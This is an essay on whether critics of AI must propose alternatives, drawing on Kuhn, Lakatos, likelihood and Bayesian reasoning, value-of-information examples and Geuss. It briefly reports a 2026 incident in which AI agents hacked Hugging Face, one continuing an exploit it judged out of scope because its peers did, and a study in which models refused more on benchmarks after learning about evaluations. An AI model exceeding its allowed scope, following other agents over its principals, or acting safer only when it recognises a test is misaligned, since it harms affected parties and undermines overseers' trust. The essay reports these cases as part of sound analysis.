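# Should AI Critics Be Expected to Build Alternatives?

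## The critics, the approaches they criticise and what is asked of them

Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, had a long public dispute on Twitter about deep learning, the technique behind most current AI systems. Deep learning programs learn from examples, while older software followed rules written by a programmer. Marcus had published a critique of the technique and challenged LeCun to read it and name something in it he disagreed with. LeCun challenged Marcus in reply to "stop making a career of criticizing it without proposing practical alternatives". In another message LeCun partly retracted this, saying that people may obviously criticise without proposing alternatives, but that only those who propose a solution get credit for solving a problem. The Next Web's *World renowned AI experts duke it out on Twitter*, which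 covered a week of the wider dispute in November 2018, called the dispute a classic match of big tech against academia.

LeCun's challenge reflects the alternative requirement, the norm that a critic should propose or build something better. Some people won't listen to a critic who doesn't meet it, while others listen but give the criticism less weight. Whether the norm is a good one depends on what happens to a field when some of its members only criticise. This raises the questions of whether such criticism has value of its own, how it helps or harms the field, and how funders and readers should treat it.

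### How developers build AI and try to align it

Most of the criticism concerns the dominant approach, the method that receives most of a field's people, money and prestige at a given time. In AI, that is scaling up large neural networks. A neural network passes data through layers of simple connected units, and each connection has a strength, called a weight. When the network gets a training example wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights to bring the output closer to the right one, without anyone specifying what the network should detect.

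The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than a hundred experts, describes how developers turn this idea into a product. In pre-training, they run billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio through the network, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the result using examples of good answers, rewards for outputs that people prefer and, in mathematics and programming, rewards for verifiably correct answers. Until recently, most progress came from bigger networks and more data, but more of it now comes from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use, which lets a model write out intermediate steps before it answers. Developers also build agents by connecting models to browsers, memory and other tools so that the models can pursue a goal over many steps.

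Building a leading AI system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Cheaper methods, such as training a small model to imitate the outputs of a large one, depend on a large model that somebody has already built, so they are of little use to a critic who thinks the whole approach is mistaken. Asking AI critics to build something better therefore demands more of them than it would in a field where one person can develop a rival method in a few months.

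Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. A model that has only been pre-trained may answer a question well while spewing obscenities. The most common remedy is to train it on human preferences. The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment*, an essay critical of the practice, clearly explains the steps. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model produces two responses and a person picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second model to predict what people would pick, then use its judgments to improve the first. A newer variant, direct preference optimisation, learns from the comparisons directly. In both methods, the data record what people chose but not why. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) objects that the resulting policy is encoded in the model's weights, where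 outsiders can hardly audit it.

Written principles are one response. In Constitutional AI, people write a list of principles and the AI system gives feedback by judging responses against it. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, publishes its constitution, which *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes as a key part of the company's training process. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, also publishes a description of how its models should behave. The company reorganised it around five values, including faithfulness to human intent, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, dated 29 October 2026.

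Training shapes what a model does but doesn't show what happens inside it. Interpretability researchers try to work that out from the network's internal activity. One use of this research is to warn of misbehaviour. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites work that looks for signs of it in a model's attention maps, which record how strongly the model connects different parts of its input. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still describes the inner workings of models as poorly understood.

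AI-assisted oversight starts from a different worry, that people will be unable to judge the work of systems more capable than themselves. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the plan roughly as follows: developers go as far as they can with methods like RLHF, then use smarter AI systems to amplify human supervision, and finally have minimally aligned systems help with alignment research. The post says this is probably the closest thing anyone has to a plausible plan, but also calls it "underwhelmingly unambitious". *AI Finds A Way* (2026) argues that even oversight that worked at any scale would leave open whose values the system should follow.

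### Non-building critics, testers and rival builders

A non-building critic argues that an approach is wrong, unsafe or oversold without developing a rival to it. A current example is Großmann, of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, who made a three-part argument in November 2026. First, human intentions and values conflict, change over time and may shift under the influence of AI, so they don't provide a single fixed target. Second, even if developers choose a target, no general procedure can guarantee that a complex system will meet it in every situation. Third, systems that each meet their target can still cause harm together.

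Großmann recommends continuous monitoring of AI's effects on society, clear responsibility for those who deploy agents, and institutions that can absorb shocks. Großmann presents these measures as a complement to technical alignment, and none of them is another way of getting a model to do what people intend. Großmann is therefore a non-building critic by the definition above. A reader with a broader notion of an alternative would disagree, and some disputes about the alternative requirement are really about what should count as an alternative.

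A tester runs experiments on an approach, such as replications or attempts to break it, without offering an alternative. Großmann reports a 2026 experiment in which Shen and colleagues compared individual agents with organisations of several agents, using models trained to follow Claude's constitution. The organisations met business goals more effectively but followed the constitution's ethical principles less well. Großmann uses the result to argue that alignment does not carry over from individuals to groups, but concedes that nobody had shown the individual agents to be perfectly aligned. The measurement is useful even to someone who rejects that argument, including a developer who wants to fix the fault.

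LeCun has become a rival builder, a critic who also develops a competing system, method or research programme. In November 2025 he decided to leave Meta, formerly Facebook, after twelve years. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he left because he thinks large language models, the networks behind chatbots, are useful but will not lead to real intelligence. His new company, AMI, is developing "world models", which are supposed to understand the physical world as a child or an animal does. AMI raised $1.03 billion before it was three months old, at a valuation of $3.5 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). The funding is good evidence that investors take his criticism seriously, but not that world models work better.

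The labels describe what someone does about one approach at one time, and people move between them. In a panel discussion published by MIT Technology Review, for example, Marcus argued for hybrids of deep learning and classical AI, the older tradition of explicit rules and symbols. Marcus also founded a company, Robust.AI, and again recommended exploring the combination in an interview with Communications of the ACM, while admitting that it would not be sufficient. This is a direction for research, but it is harder to say whether it is a "practical alternative" in the sense of LeCun's challenge.

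### What the critics object to

"AI" is a poor name for what critics oppose. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) argue in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* that the term doesn't refer to any one coherent thing, and that people who protest against AI as though it were a single agent reinforce the hype and power of the companies they oppose. Criticism of "AI" includes at least four different objections.

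One criticism is that a method will not reach its goal. LeCun says that language models will not lead to real intelligence. The Gradient's essay says that preference training will not prevent catastrophe, because it produces a chatbot that sounds good and a product that people will pay for without changing the model's underlying capabilities. The essay explicitly does not ask the companies to stop, and it grants that their methods may help against some concrete harms.

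The harm AI causes now is a separate issue, since a method can meet every goal its developers set and still do a lot of harm. Minimum Viable Blog's *The case against generative AI* (2026) lists more than fifty reasons to reject the technology, including low-quality content across the internet, more expensive consumer electronics and nonconsensual pornography.

Another charge is that a method is unsafe, meaning that it may produce systems that act against their developers' wishes. LeCun doubts language models but does not make this charge. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) asked him about an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face. LeCun blamed leaky sandboxes, the closed environments that should have contained the agents, and said that the agents were doing exactly what people had asked of them.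 Großmann cites METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which interpreted the episode very differently and called it a "misalignment incident". One agent had written that the exploit was outside the intended scope, but carried on because its peers were doing the same.

The most far-reaching objection is that nobody should build the technology yet, or ever. Großmann quotes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants all AI development to stop until someone solves the alignment problem. People can share this fear without accepting the conclusion. *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a round-up of responses to a 2025 book that argues for a halt, mentions a commentator who in effect endorses the book's first two parts but strongly opposes the policies in the third.

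Critics with different targets often criticise each other. In March 2023 an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. It gathered over 30,000 signatures, but researchers who worked on AI's existing harms attacked it for focusing on speculative ones. In *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) trace much of this conflict to differences in values and academic culture, and to one factual disagreement, over how likely AI is to escape human control. They also find much common ground, including support for many of the same regulations.

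What counts as an alternative depends on the criticism. A critic who says that language models cannot reach human-level intelligence could propose a different architecture. One who objects to fake pornography might propose a law. Critics who want development to stop have already made their proposal, and asking them to build a better system assumes that development should continue, which they deny.

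### Three versions of the alternative requirement

Some demands made of AI critics resemble the demand that they build an alternative, but are different. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), writing for the company Mechanize in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the people who accuse them of endangering the world have no standard argument they could answer. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *The left is missing out on AI*, criticises the political left for mocking and ignoring AI instead of engaging with it seriously. A critic can meet both complaints by learning the subject and arguing clearly, without building anything. Cecile (2026), in *AI sucks. Hating it is not enough*, comes closer to demanding an alternative. Cecile shares much of the hostility to AI, but tells fellow opponents that they cannot uninvent it or boycott it out of existence and must aim for more. This is a demand for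 a political strategy, which is a kind of alternative, though not a technical one.

The alternative requirement has three versions. In the strict version, criticism without an alternative does not count, so the critic should offer one or keep quiet. In the weight version, anyone may criticise, but criticism deserves more weight when it comes with an alternative, for example because trying to build something has taught the critic where the difficulties lie. The share version concerns the make-up of a field rather than the merit of any one argument. It is the view that a field can support only a limited share of people who never build, since somebody has to produce the work that the others criticise.

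Anyone who accepts the strict version in effect accepts the weight version too, because criticism that nobody hears carries no weight. The reverse isn't true, since a reviewer may put more trust in critics who have built systems and still read a paper by someone who has not. LeCun's challenge to Marcus sounds like the strict version, but his follow-up message rejects it. He then makes a separate point about who deserves credit for a solution, which one can accept without holding any of the three versions.

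The share version doesn't depend on discounting the arguments of critics who don't build. A funder may believe that an objection is equally sound whoever raises it and still decline to pay for a tenth critic in a field with three builders. Someone can also consistently discount each argument from non-building critics and think that AI has far too few such critics, given how much money is invested in a single approach. Supporters of the share version must also decide how to count testers, who offer no rival approach but produce results that builders can use.

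### How criticism without an alternative could have value

An objection that comes without an alternative is useful only if it changes what other people believe or do. Most directly, it can correct a belief. If Großmann is right that nobody can certify alignment in general, a regulator who learns this will trust a certificate less, whether or not a better one exists. Criticism can also redirect effort, as when researchers leave a method they have come to doubt or a funder moves money to a neglected one. Großmann hopes for something like this, and wants society to invest in resilience now instead of waiting for a solution that may never come. But a mistaken critic can draw people away from work that would have succeeded.

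Criticism might also delay a premature consensus, because people in a field have a reason to keep testing several options while some of their colleagues remain unconvinced. The extra testing is valuable if the favourite turns out to be wrong, but wastes resources if it was right.

Finally, criticism can improve the tests a field uses to judge its progress. Großmann cites a 2026 experiment by Deckenbach and colleagues, who further trained models on texts describing evaluation procedures. The models then refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks, which suggests that some of the safety these benchmarks measure comes from a model's familiarity with being tested. Developers can act on that finding even if no one proposes a different way of building AI.

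## How an objection without an alternative can change a decision

### Undercutting and rebutting objections

Most reasons for believing something about an AI system are defeasible, meaning that later information may force people to withdraw the conclusion. Pollock, in *Defeasible Reasoning*, calls such information a defeater and distinguishes two kinds. In his example, someone who has seen many white swans has a reason to believe that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, then tells them that not all swans are white. His report is a rebutting defeater, because it gives a reason to think the conclusion false. Next Simon, whom they trust, tells them that Herbert is incompetent. Simon's remark is an undercutting defeater, because it attacks the step from the evidence to the conclusion. Herbert may still be right by accident, but his word no longer supports what he said.

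AI critics make both kinds of objection. Suppose a developer infers that a model is safe from its high refusal rate on a safety benchmark. The experiment by Deckenbach and colleagues undercuts that inference, because models in it refused more harmful requests on benchmarks after training on texts about evaluation. The model may still be safe, but the score is a weaker reason to think so. Now suppose the developer claims that its agents stay within the scope people set for them. During the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, an agent called an exploit out of scope and carried on anyway. That is a reason to think the claim is false, so it supports a rebutting objection. LeCun replies that the agents were doing what people had asked, which is an attempt to undercut the step from the incident to misalignment. If he succeeds, the developer's claim stands again, just as Simon's remark restores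 the belief that all swans are white.

None of these objections includes a better benchmark or agent, and adding one would not change their logical force. How much an undercutting objection should change someone's mind depends on what else supports the claim. On Pollock's account, a conclusion remains justified as long as one argument for it is undefeated, so these objections only slightly weaken a developer's claim if it is also supported by good results from tests that the model could not have recognised. A developer with only the benchmark should suspend judgment.

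### The case that a theory needs a rival before it can fail

Many philosophers of science have doubted that objections alone can bring down a theory. Kuhn (1962), in *The Response to Crisis*, a chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, argued that scientists may lose faith in a theory that keeps failing to fit the facts, but do not give it up until they have a replacement. For sixty years after Newton's first calculation, his theory yielded only half the observed motion of the moon's perigee, the point of its orbit closest to the Earth. A few people proposed changing the law of gravity, but nobody took them very seriously. In 1750 the mathematician Clairaut showed that his colleagues had applied the theory wrongly and that the law could stand. Mercury's motion did not fit either, but that discrepancy disappeared only when general relativity replaced Newton's theory. Before they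 were solved, the two problems looked much alike. Kuhn concluded that to reject a paradigm, his word for the framework a field works in, without adopting another is to reject science itself, and that colleagues will see anyone who does so as "the carpenter who blames his tools".

In *Science as Successful Prediction*, Lakatos (1970) counted a theory as falsified only when someone had proposed another that predicted new facts, explained everything the old theory got right, and had had some of its new predictions confirmed. "There is no falsification before the emergence of a better theory", he wrote. Defenders can nearly always rescue a theory by adding an assumption, he argued, so a refutation without an alternative shows only that they have not yet thought of the right assumption. New theories also start with unexplained failures, many of them inherited, so scientists who dropped every theory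 with such failures would have no theories left.

This applies quite directly to AI. When a critic lists language models' mistakes, a defender can answer that more data or further training will remove them, and nobody can tell from the list alone whether that is a sound prediction or an excuse. But Kuhn and Lakatos were writing about when a field should give up the theory that guides its research. Researchers need a theory to work with, but a hospital can turn down a diagnostic system whose errors nobody understands and keep relying on its doctors.

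In Kuhn's and Lakatos's accounts, people who have no replacement theory can still do useful work. Kuhn quotes a letter that the physicist Wolfgang Pauli wrote months before Heisenberg opened the way to a new quantum theory. Pauli called physics "terribly confused" and wished he had been a film comedian instead. He could see that the old theory was failing without knowing what would replace it. Kuhn thought that a new theory is likely to appear only when people feel that the old tradition has gone badly astray. If he was right, critics who spread that feeling may help bring about the replacement. Lakatos conceded that the theory that finally defeats an old one often comes after the evidence against it. A tester's result may therefore look like a curiosity for years and become decisive once someone can explain it, provided somebody recorded it.

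### Whether evidence always compares two hypotheses

Kuhn allows that observations can conflict with a theory that has no rival, even if they can't dislodge it. Lakatos was stricter, and counted a result as evidence against a theory only if it supported a rival that also explained the theory's successes. In *Intelligent Design and Probability Reasoning*, Sober (2002) uses probability to argue that evidence about most theories has to be comparative. In ordinary logic, if a theory implies that something cannot happen and it happens, the theory is false. Sober shows that this rule does not extend to probabilities, because a theory can make an event very improbable without being probably false when the event happens. The chance of drawing the seven of hearts from a normal pack of cards is only 1 in 52, but someone who draws it has no reason to suspect the pack.

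Nor does an improbable result always count slightly against a theory. Sober borrows an example from the statistician Richard Royall, in which a valet fetches one of two urns. In one urn 2% of the balls are white, and in the other 0.0001%. The first ball drawn is white. This was unlikely if the valet brought the 2% urn, but it was 20,000 times less likely if he brought the other, so the white ball is strong evidence for the 2% urn. Sober and Royall generalise from such cases to the law of likelihood. Under this rule, an observation E supports one hypothesis, H1, better than a competitor, H2, exactly when

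Pr(E | H1) > Pr(E | H2),

where Pr(E | H) is the probability of E if H is true. Likelihoodists hold that evidence never does more than this. It favours one hypothesis over another and is not for or against anything on its own. On this view, a chatbot's failure at a simple puzzle tells against the claim that language models will reach human-level intelligence only if the failure was more probable on some rival view. A system on its way to general intelligence might fail some puzzles too.

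Sober makes an exception for theories that strictly rule out an observation. If that observation is made, it refutes the theory without any comparison to an alternative theory. For example, a tester can refute a developer's claim that no prompt can make its model give instructions for a weapon by finding one prompt that does.

The comparative view also places demands on people who have an alternative. In the conclusion to *Evidence and Evolution* (2008), Sober criticises the "lazy way" to test a favourite hypothesis, which is to attack one competitor and declare the favourite the only one left. His target is intelligent design, whose supporters list things that evolution supposedly makes improbable but never say how probable design would make them. Someone building a rival to language models could make the same mistake. The failures of language models support world models only to the extent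 that world models would lead us to expect those failures.

A rival hypothesis is also easy to invent. A blog post on the philosophy of statistics, *BREAKING THE (Royall) LAW! (of likelihood) (C)* (2014), quotes Royall on a troublesome case. Someone turns over the top card of a shuffled pack and finds the ace of diamonds. If all 52 cards were aces of diamonds, this result would be certain, so the law of likelihood favours that hypothesis over a normal pack by a factor of 52. Any other card would equally favour a pack made up of copies of that card. Royall answered that people who find this disturbing are confusing evidence with belief, since they can accept that the card favours the trick pack and still think trick packs are very rare. That may be a good defence of the law, but the example is a poor argument for demanding alternatives, because a critic can always invent one that fits the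 known facts.

### Fisher's tests and the alternative hypothesis

Statisticians had argued over the same issue since the 1930s. *The Fisher, Neyman-Pearson Theories of Testing Hypotheses* (Lehmann, 1993) traces R. A. Fisher's dispute with Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson. In a significance test as Fisher practised it, the researcher states one hypothesis, called the null, and calculates how often data at least as extreme as those observed would occur if it were true. A very low probability is a reason to doubt the null. Neyman and Pearson asked why a researcher should use one test rather than another. Their answer required the researcher to state an alternative hypothesis and consider two errors: rejecting the null when it is true and accepting it when it is false. The best test keeps the risk of the first error below a chosen limit and makes the risk of the second as small as possible. A test's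 power is the chance that it rejects the null when a given alternative is true.

An invented example shows what each side was defending. A developer claims that its agent breaks the rules in at most 1% of tasks, and a tester finds 30 violations in 1,000 independent tasks. If the claim were true, 30 or more violations would turn up in fewer than one in a million such tests. This is a Fisherian argument, and it seems a good one even though the tester has not proposed another rate. If the tester had instead run only 100 tasks and found two violations, interpreting the result would require knowing how likely the test was to detect a higher rate. If the true rate were 3%, a standard test on 100 tasks, with less than a 5% risk of wrongly rejecting the developer's claim, would reject it only about 35% of the time. The tester has to name an alternative rate, such as 3%, to calculate that probability.

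Fisher objected that nobody can calculate the probability of the second kind of error from the null hypothesis alone, because it depends on how closely the unknown truth resembles the null. In *Fisher's alternative to the alternative*, Senn (2014) quotes a letter in which Fisher complained of "hidden postulates" that only extensive experience could justify, and interprets these as alternative hypotheses. In Fisher's view, a researcher who sees something odd wants to know whether it deserves attention, and can find out before having a theory of its cause.

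Sober sides against Fisher. If a fair coin is tossed 1,000 times, every exact sequence of heads and tails has the same tiny probability, (½)^1000, and it would be absurd to count each one as evidence that the coin is biased. This is a serious objection to treating improbability alone as evidence, but it has less force against a researcher who decided beforehand to count heads. According to Lehmann, Fisher assumed that experimenters know which discrepancy interests them before they choose a test. Another post on the same blog, *How likelihoodists exaggerate evidence from statistical tests*, makes a more general complaint, mocking likelihoodists for arguing that a rival method's ability to handle an important kind of testing problem is a bad thing when their own method can't handle it.

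The dispute continues. Cousineau (2025), in *There are no alternative hypotheses in tests of null hypotheses*, goes through the calculation behind a standard comparison of two group averages and finds that no step uses a specific alternative. If the result is not extreme, the researcher should say "we still don't know" rather than accept the null. Cousineau recommends that teachers drop the alternative hypothesis from such tests, but approves of a compromise proposed by the psychologist Jacob Cohen, in which researchers choose a specific alternative when they plan a study, use it to decide how much data to collect, and then forget it. Lehmann also thought the two theories were complementary in practice. Naming an alternative helps a tester design a test that could detect a fault, though an anomaly can deserve attention before anyone has explained it.

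Even if the likelihoodists are right, though, they require only an alternative hypothesis, which is much less than an alternative approach. For example, "The agent breaks the rules in 3% of tasks" is a rival to the developer's claim. In the benchmark experiment, one hypothesis was that refusals reflect a general reluctance to do harm, and the other was that they partly reflect familiarity with tests. A critic can propose hypotheses like these, and say what each predicts, without building anything. Lakatos asks for more, a replacement theory with successes of its own, but he does not ask for a working system.

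### Moving probability to "something else"

Some critics think that a method won't work, or that the accepted explanation of its success is wrong, but can't say what is true instead. Bayesian statisticians, who assign probabilities to hypotheses and revise them as evidence comes in, account for such objections by adding a catch-all hypothesis that none of the named ones is true. An objection can then lower the probability of every named hypothesis and raise that of the catch-all.

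The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* illustrates the idea with a medical example. Before doctors discover a new disease, it is part of the catch-all, the unnamed possible causes of their patients' symptoms. After the discovery, it becomes a separate hypothesis. A doctor who noticed that no known disease fitted the symptoms well would have been right to move probability to the catch-all before anyone could name the disease.

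Nobody knows what the catch-all predicts. In a debate published in 1962 and reprinted as *The “catch-all” factor* (2015), the statistician George Barnard asked L. J. Savage, a leading Bayesian, for the probability that a penny comes up heads given "something else". Savage admitted that such a probability is likely to be vague, but thought the method workable if one can honestly say that "something else" is improbable. Dennis Lindley, another Bayesian, was content to give the catch-all a small probability, ε, and state the probabilities of the other hypotheses on the condition that it is false. Barnard pointed out that ε "may be anything up to 1" and that choosing that letter has "an emotional significance".

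Some invented figures show how much the conclusion depends on the probability of the critic's result under the catch-all, "something else". A researcher gives probability 0.7 to the developers' account of why their method works, 0.2 to one known rival account and 0.1 to the catch-all. A critic then produces a result that had a probability of 0.1 on either named account. By Bayes' theorem, the new probability of each hypothesis is its old probability multiplied by the probability it gave the result, divided by the sum of these products over all three. If the result had a probability of 0.9 under the catch-all, the developers' account falls from 0.7 to about 0.39 and the catch-all rises to 0.5. If that figure was 0.1, the probabilities don't change. If it was 0.01, the developers' account rises to about 0.77. In all three cases the developers' account remains 3.5 times as probable as its known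 rival, and this ratio is the part of the calculation that Lindley thought safe.

A radical critic of AI rejects Savage's condition, because someone who believes the field has not yet had the right idea thinks that "something else" is very probable. Wenmackers and Romeijn propose representing the catch-all by a set of probabilities instead of one. They would also split it into a new hypothesis and a smaller catch-all whenever someone proposes a new theory, keeping the ratios among the old hypotheses the same. This represents the ignorance more accurately, but it means that an unspecific objection may leave people with a wide range of defensible beliefs. A critic can narrow that range by saying what they would expect to see if the accepted account were wrong, which is much easier than building a rival system.

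### What an alarm is worth

Someone who has to decide whether to use a method can't just suspend judgment, because doing nothing is also a choice. The value of information is how much learning something before a decision improves its expected result. The central theorem is that free information never makes the expected result worse for a decision maker who uses it rationally. It is usually credited to I. J. Good, who proved it in 1967, but *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) identifies a 1931 paper by Hosiasson as a neglected forerunner. A Stanford teaching slide, *Value-of-Information*, notes that information has no value if you will not change your decision.

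The following illustration applies both rules to a critic. A developer is considering approach A, which pays 100 if it is sound and −50 if it is not. The probability that A is sound is 0.6, and holding back pays 0. Without further information, A is worth

0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (−50) = 40,

so the developer goes ahead.

Now a critic examines A and either raises an alarm or stays silent. The critic has no alternative to propose and is far from infallible, raising an alarm in 70% of the cases where A is unsound and in 20% of those where it is sound. The overall probability of an alarm is therefore 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.40. After an alarm, the probability that A is sound falls to 0.12 / 0.40 = 0.3, and A is worth 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × (−50) = −5. The developer does better to hold back and get 0. After silence, the probability that A is sound rises to 0.48 / 0.60 = 0.8, A is worth 70, and the developer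 goes ahead. The expected value with the critic is

0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 0 = 42.

The critic has raised the value of the decision from 40 to 42 without proposing anything.

Next, suppose somebody else has developed an alternative that is reliably worth 30. Without the critic, the developer would ignore it, because A is worth 40. With the critic, the developer switches to it after an alarm, and the expected value becomes 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 30 = 54. The critic now adds 14 instead of 2.

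If the developer is going to use A whatever the critic finds, the value is 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × (−5) = 40, the same as without the critic, even though the developer is now better informed.

Finally, suppose the critic raises false alarms more often, in 50% of the cases where A is sound. An alarm then lowers the probability that A is sound only to about 0.52. A is still worth about 27.6, which is better than holding back, so without an alternative the developer ignores the alarm and the gain is 0. With the alternative, the developer switches after an alarm, but the alternative is worth 30, barely more than A, so the gain is only about 1.4.

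| Situation | False alarms when A is sound | Value without critic | Value with critic | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or holding back | 20% | 40 | 42 | 2 |
| A, holding back or an alternative worth 30 | 20% | 40 | 54 | 14 |
| A whatever the critic finds | 20% | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| A or holding back | 50% | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| A, holding back or an alternative worth 30 | 50% | 40 | 41.4 | 1.4 |

### Why other options matter so much

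The gain is only 2 because correct alarms save the developer little more than false ones cost. The critic gives a correct alarm in 28% of all cases, and each one saves the developer a loss of 50, for an average saving of 14 per case. The critic gives a false alarm in 12% of all cases, and each one costs the developer a profit of 100, for an average cost of 12 per case. If the developer has an alternative worth 30, a correct alarm is worth 80, because the developer gets 30 instead of losing 50, and a false alarm costs only 70. The averages become 22.4 and 8.4, so the gain rises from 2 to 14.

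By the same calculation, without the alternative, the critic's alarms are worth heeding only if the critic raises them in fewer than about 23% of the cases where A is sound. Having the alternative raises that limit to about 53%. A field with several workable methods can therefore use much less reliable critics than a field with only one.

A critic is useful only if the developer has some other option, but waiting may be enough, as it is in the first row of the table. Critics who call for a halt to AI development recommend a form of waiting. If the developer would lose more than 5 by holding back, say because a competitor would take the market, going ahead would be the better choice even after an alarm, and the critic in the first example would add nothing. Merkhofer (1977), in *The Value of Information Given Decision Flexibility*, studied in general how the value of information depends on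 the options available, and treated the value of perfect information under full flexibility as an upper limit. In the example, a critic who never made a mistake would raise the value from 40 to 60 if the developer could hold back, but would add nothing if the developer could not.

The alternative also need not come from the critic. The 30 could be the value of an older method, another company's product, or a version of A that the developer repairs once the alarm has shown where the fault lies. The alternative requirement tends to hide that criticism and an alternative add more value together here than they do separately. The alternative adds nothing by itself, because a developer who has heard no criticism prefers A. Criticism alone adds 2, and the two together add 14. If the developer refused to listen until the critic had built something, someone else's alternative would go unused.

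A better alternative does not always make the critic more valuable, because criticism is worth most when the choice is close. In this example, the critic's contribution is largest, at 18, when the alternative is worth 40, the same as A. Above 40, the developer would choose the alternative without a critic, so the critic is useful only when their silence leads the developer to choose A instead. Once the alternative is worth 70 or more, the critic adds nothing, because even a clean report would not make A the better choice.

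The same reasoning applies to undercutting objections, which only weaken the evidence for A. If the developer's only other option is to hold back, it should go ahead as long as the probability that A is sound exceeds one third. If the alternative is also available, that probability has to exceed about 0.53. An objection that lowers it from 0.6 to 0.5 therefore reverses the decision only when the alternative is available.

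Real decisions about AI rarely come with such exact figures. *Value of Information*, a LessWrong post by a graduate student in operations research, notes that calculations like this assume a complete model of the problem, and that in choosing a career, finding out what the options are is probably harder than picking one. The calculations leave out any alternative that nobody has thought of, so they understate the value of a criticism that prompts someone to look for one. The theorem about free information also requires precise probabilities. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem does not extend to people with imprecise beliefs, under the plausible existing theories of how they should decide. Anyone who has heard an objection that amounts only to "something else is true" has imprecise beliefs of this kind.

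## Arguments over whether critics owe a better proposal

In the example of the developer and the alarm, criticism gained most of its value from an alternative, but the critic did not have to supply it. Supporters of the alternative requirement think critics should offer something better themselves, or at least do a fair share of the building. Philosophers have debated this demand as it applies to politics, and users of the forum LessWrong have debated it at great length in connection with one persistent commenter.

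### Geuss's surgeon and the directors of BP

The philosopher Geuss (2012), in *Must Criticism Be Constructive?*, discusses the common view that something is wrong with purely negative criticism. He thinks the objection is usually moral, since people suspect a critic who proposes nothing of shirking responsibility. His example is an incompetent surgeon who kills Geuss's aunt in a routine operation. Geuss can say that she should not be dead, though he may not know what would have kept her alive and need not be able to tell the surgeon how to operate. A critic meets a weak standard of constructiveness by describing what would have to be different, and a strong one by telling the responsible people what steps to take. Geuss thinks the criticism of the surgeon is sound even if it meets neither.

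The example is persuasive partly because routine operations usually succeed. If every surgeon lost patients like the aunt, her death would be a poor reason to blame this surgeon. So the criticism assumes that a better outcome was possible, even though the critic need not know how to achieve it. Someone who faults a company for releasing an unsafe model makes a similar assumption, but it is easy to defend because the company could have delayed the release.

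Geuss's other main example concerns who decides what counts as constructive. A critic tells the directors of British Petroleum that their policies waste resources and pollute. The directors reply that if they changed course, the company would go bankrupt, and Shell would take its place and do the same things. Perhaps the only remedy is for companies like BP to stop existing, but the directors are unlikely to call that constructive. Geuss concludes that the demand for constructive criticism can shift the burden of proof to the critic, who then has to fit the objection to what the directors think anyone can reasonably expect of them, and so has to accept the arrangements being criticized.

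An AI company that answers calls for a halt by pointing to less careful competitors is in much the same position as BP's directors. The answer may be true, and may be a good reason for the company not to stop alone. It is a much weaker answer to a critic addressing governments, which could restrict all the competitors at once. Whether a proposal is constructive therefore depends on whom the critic is addressing.

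Geuss also doubts that people can judge a replacement in isolation. Chopsticks can replace a knife and fork, but not for soup, and only among people who have learned to use them. The more of the surroundings a critic wants to change, the harder it is for people to agree that the replacement is better. The demand for an alternative is therefore hardest on the most radical critics, who would need to understand the world as a whole to meet it. Geuss does not exempt them entirely, since people still need food after a revolution and a new way to provide it.

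Theodor Adorno, whose call for relentlessly negative philosophy Geuss discusses, attacked the same norm in his 1969 essay "Critique". He argued that insisting on constructive criticism tames it before it starts. He conceded that critics cannot always recommend something better, but said they can often compare an institution with the standards it claims to follow, and that following those standards would already be an improvement. Some AI testers work this way. Shen and colleagues found that organisations of agents followed Claude's constitution less well than single agents did, and they did not need to write a better constitution to show this.

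In a 1978 discussion with historians, Michel Foucault faced the complaint that his book on prisons left prison staff not knowing what to do. He replied that this was more or less his aim. He wanted staff to question their familiar routines, and he expected reform to come from conflicts among the people involved, not from an intellectual's plan.

The obvious reply is that the prison staff still have prisoners to look after the next morning, and they cannot act on criticism that gives them no idea what to do. Geuss partly agrees, saying that a call for constructive criticism can be a laudable reminder to ask what is to be done. The reply is right about the group as a whole, which can do nothing with a criticism if it has no other option. It is less convincing as a demand on the critic, because the people who run a prison or train a model often know far more about the available options than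 an outsider does. Geuss concludes that a critic who accepts the demand may be abdicating responsibility just as much as one who mindlessly destroys, and that nobody can settle in advance which attitude is appropriate.

### Sabien on how critics drive builders away

LessWrong is a forum for essays about reasoning, and alignment researchers discuss much of their work there. Its users have argued more about how critics affect a community than about the logic of the requirement. In *Killing Socrates*, Sabien (2023) defends the Athenians who condemned Socrates, or at least makes their decision understandable. Sabien argues that Socrates had found a way to win arguments by only attacking. If someone called him annoying, he could ask for a definition of "annoying". If they said only a fool would need one, he could agree that he was a fool and ask again. Each question took him almost no effort and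 left the other person with work to do.

Sabien thinks a community needs one or two such critics, because without them nobody points out obvious flaws that everyone else ignores. Problems start when others notice that a critic can earn as much status as a builder for much less work. As more people take up criticism, the authors most sensitive to it leave. Critics then make up a larger share of those who remain, which makes writing less rewarding and drives out the next group of authors. Sabien calls this evaporative cooling. An influx of newcomers, such as people worried about AI, can slow the process but not reverse it.

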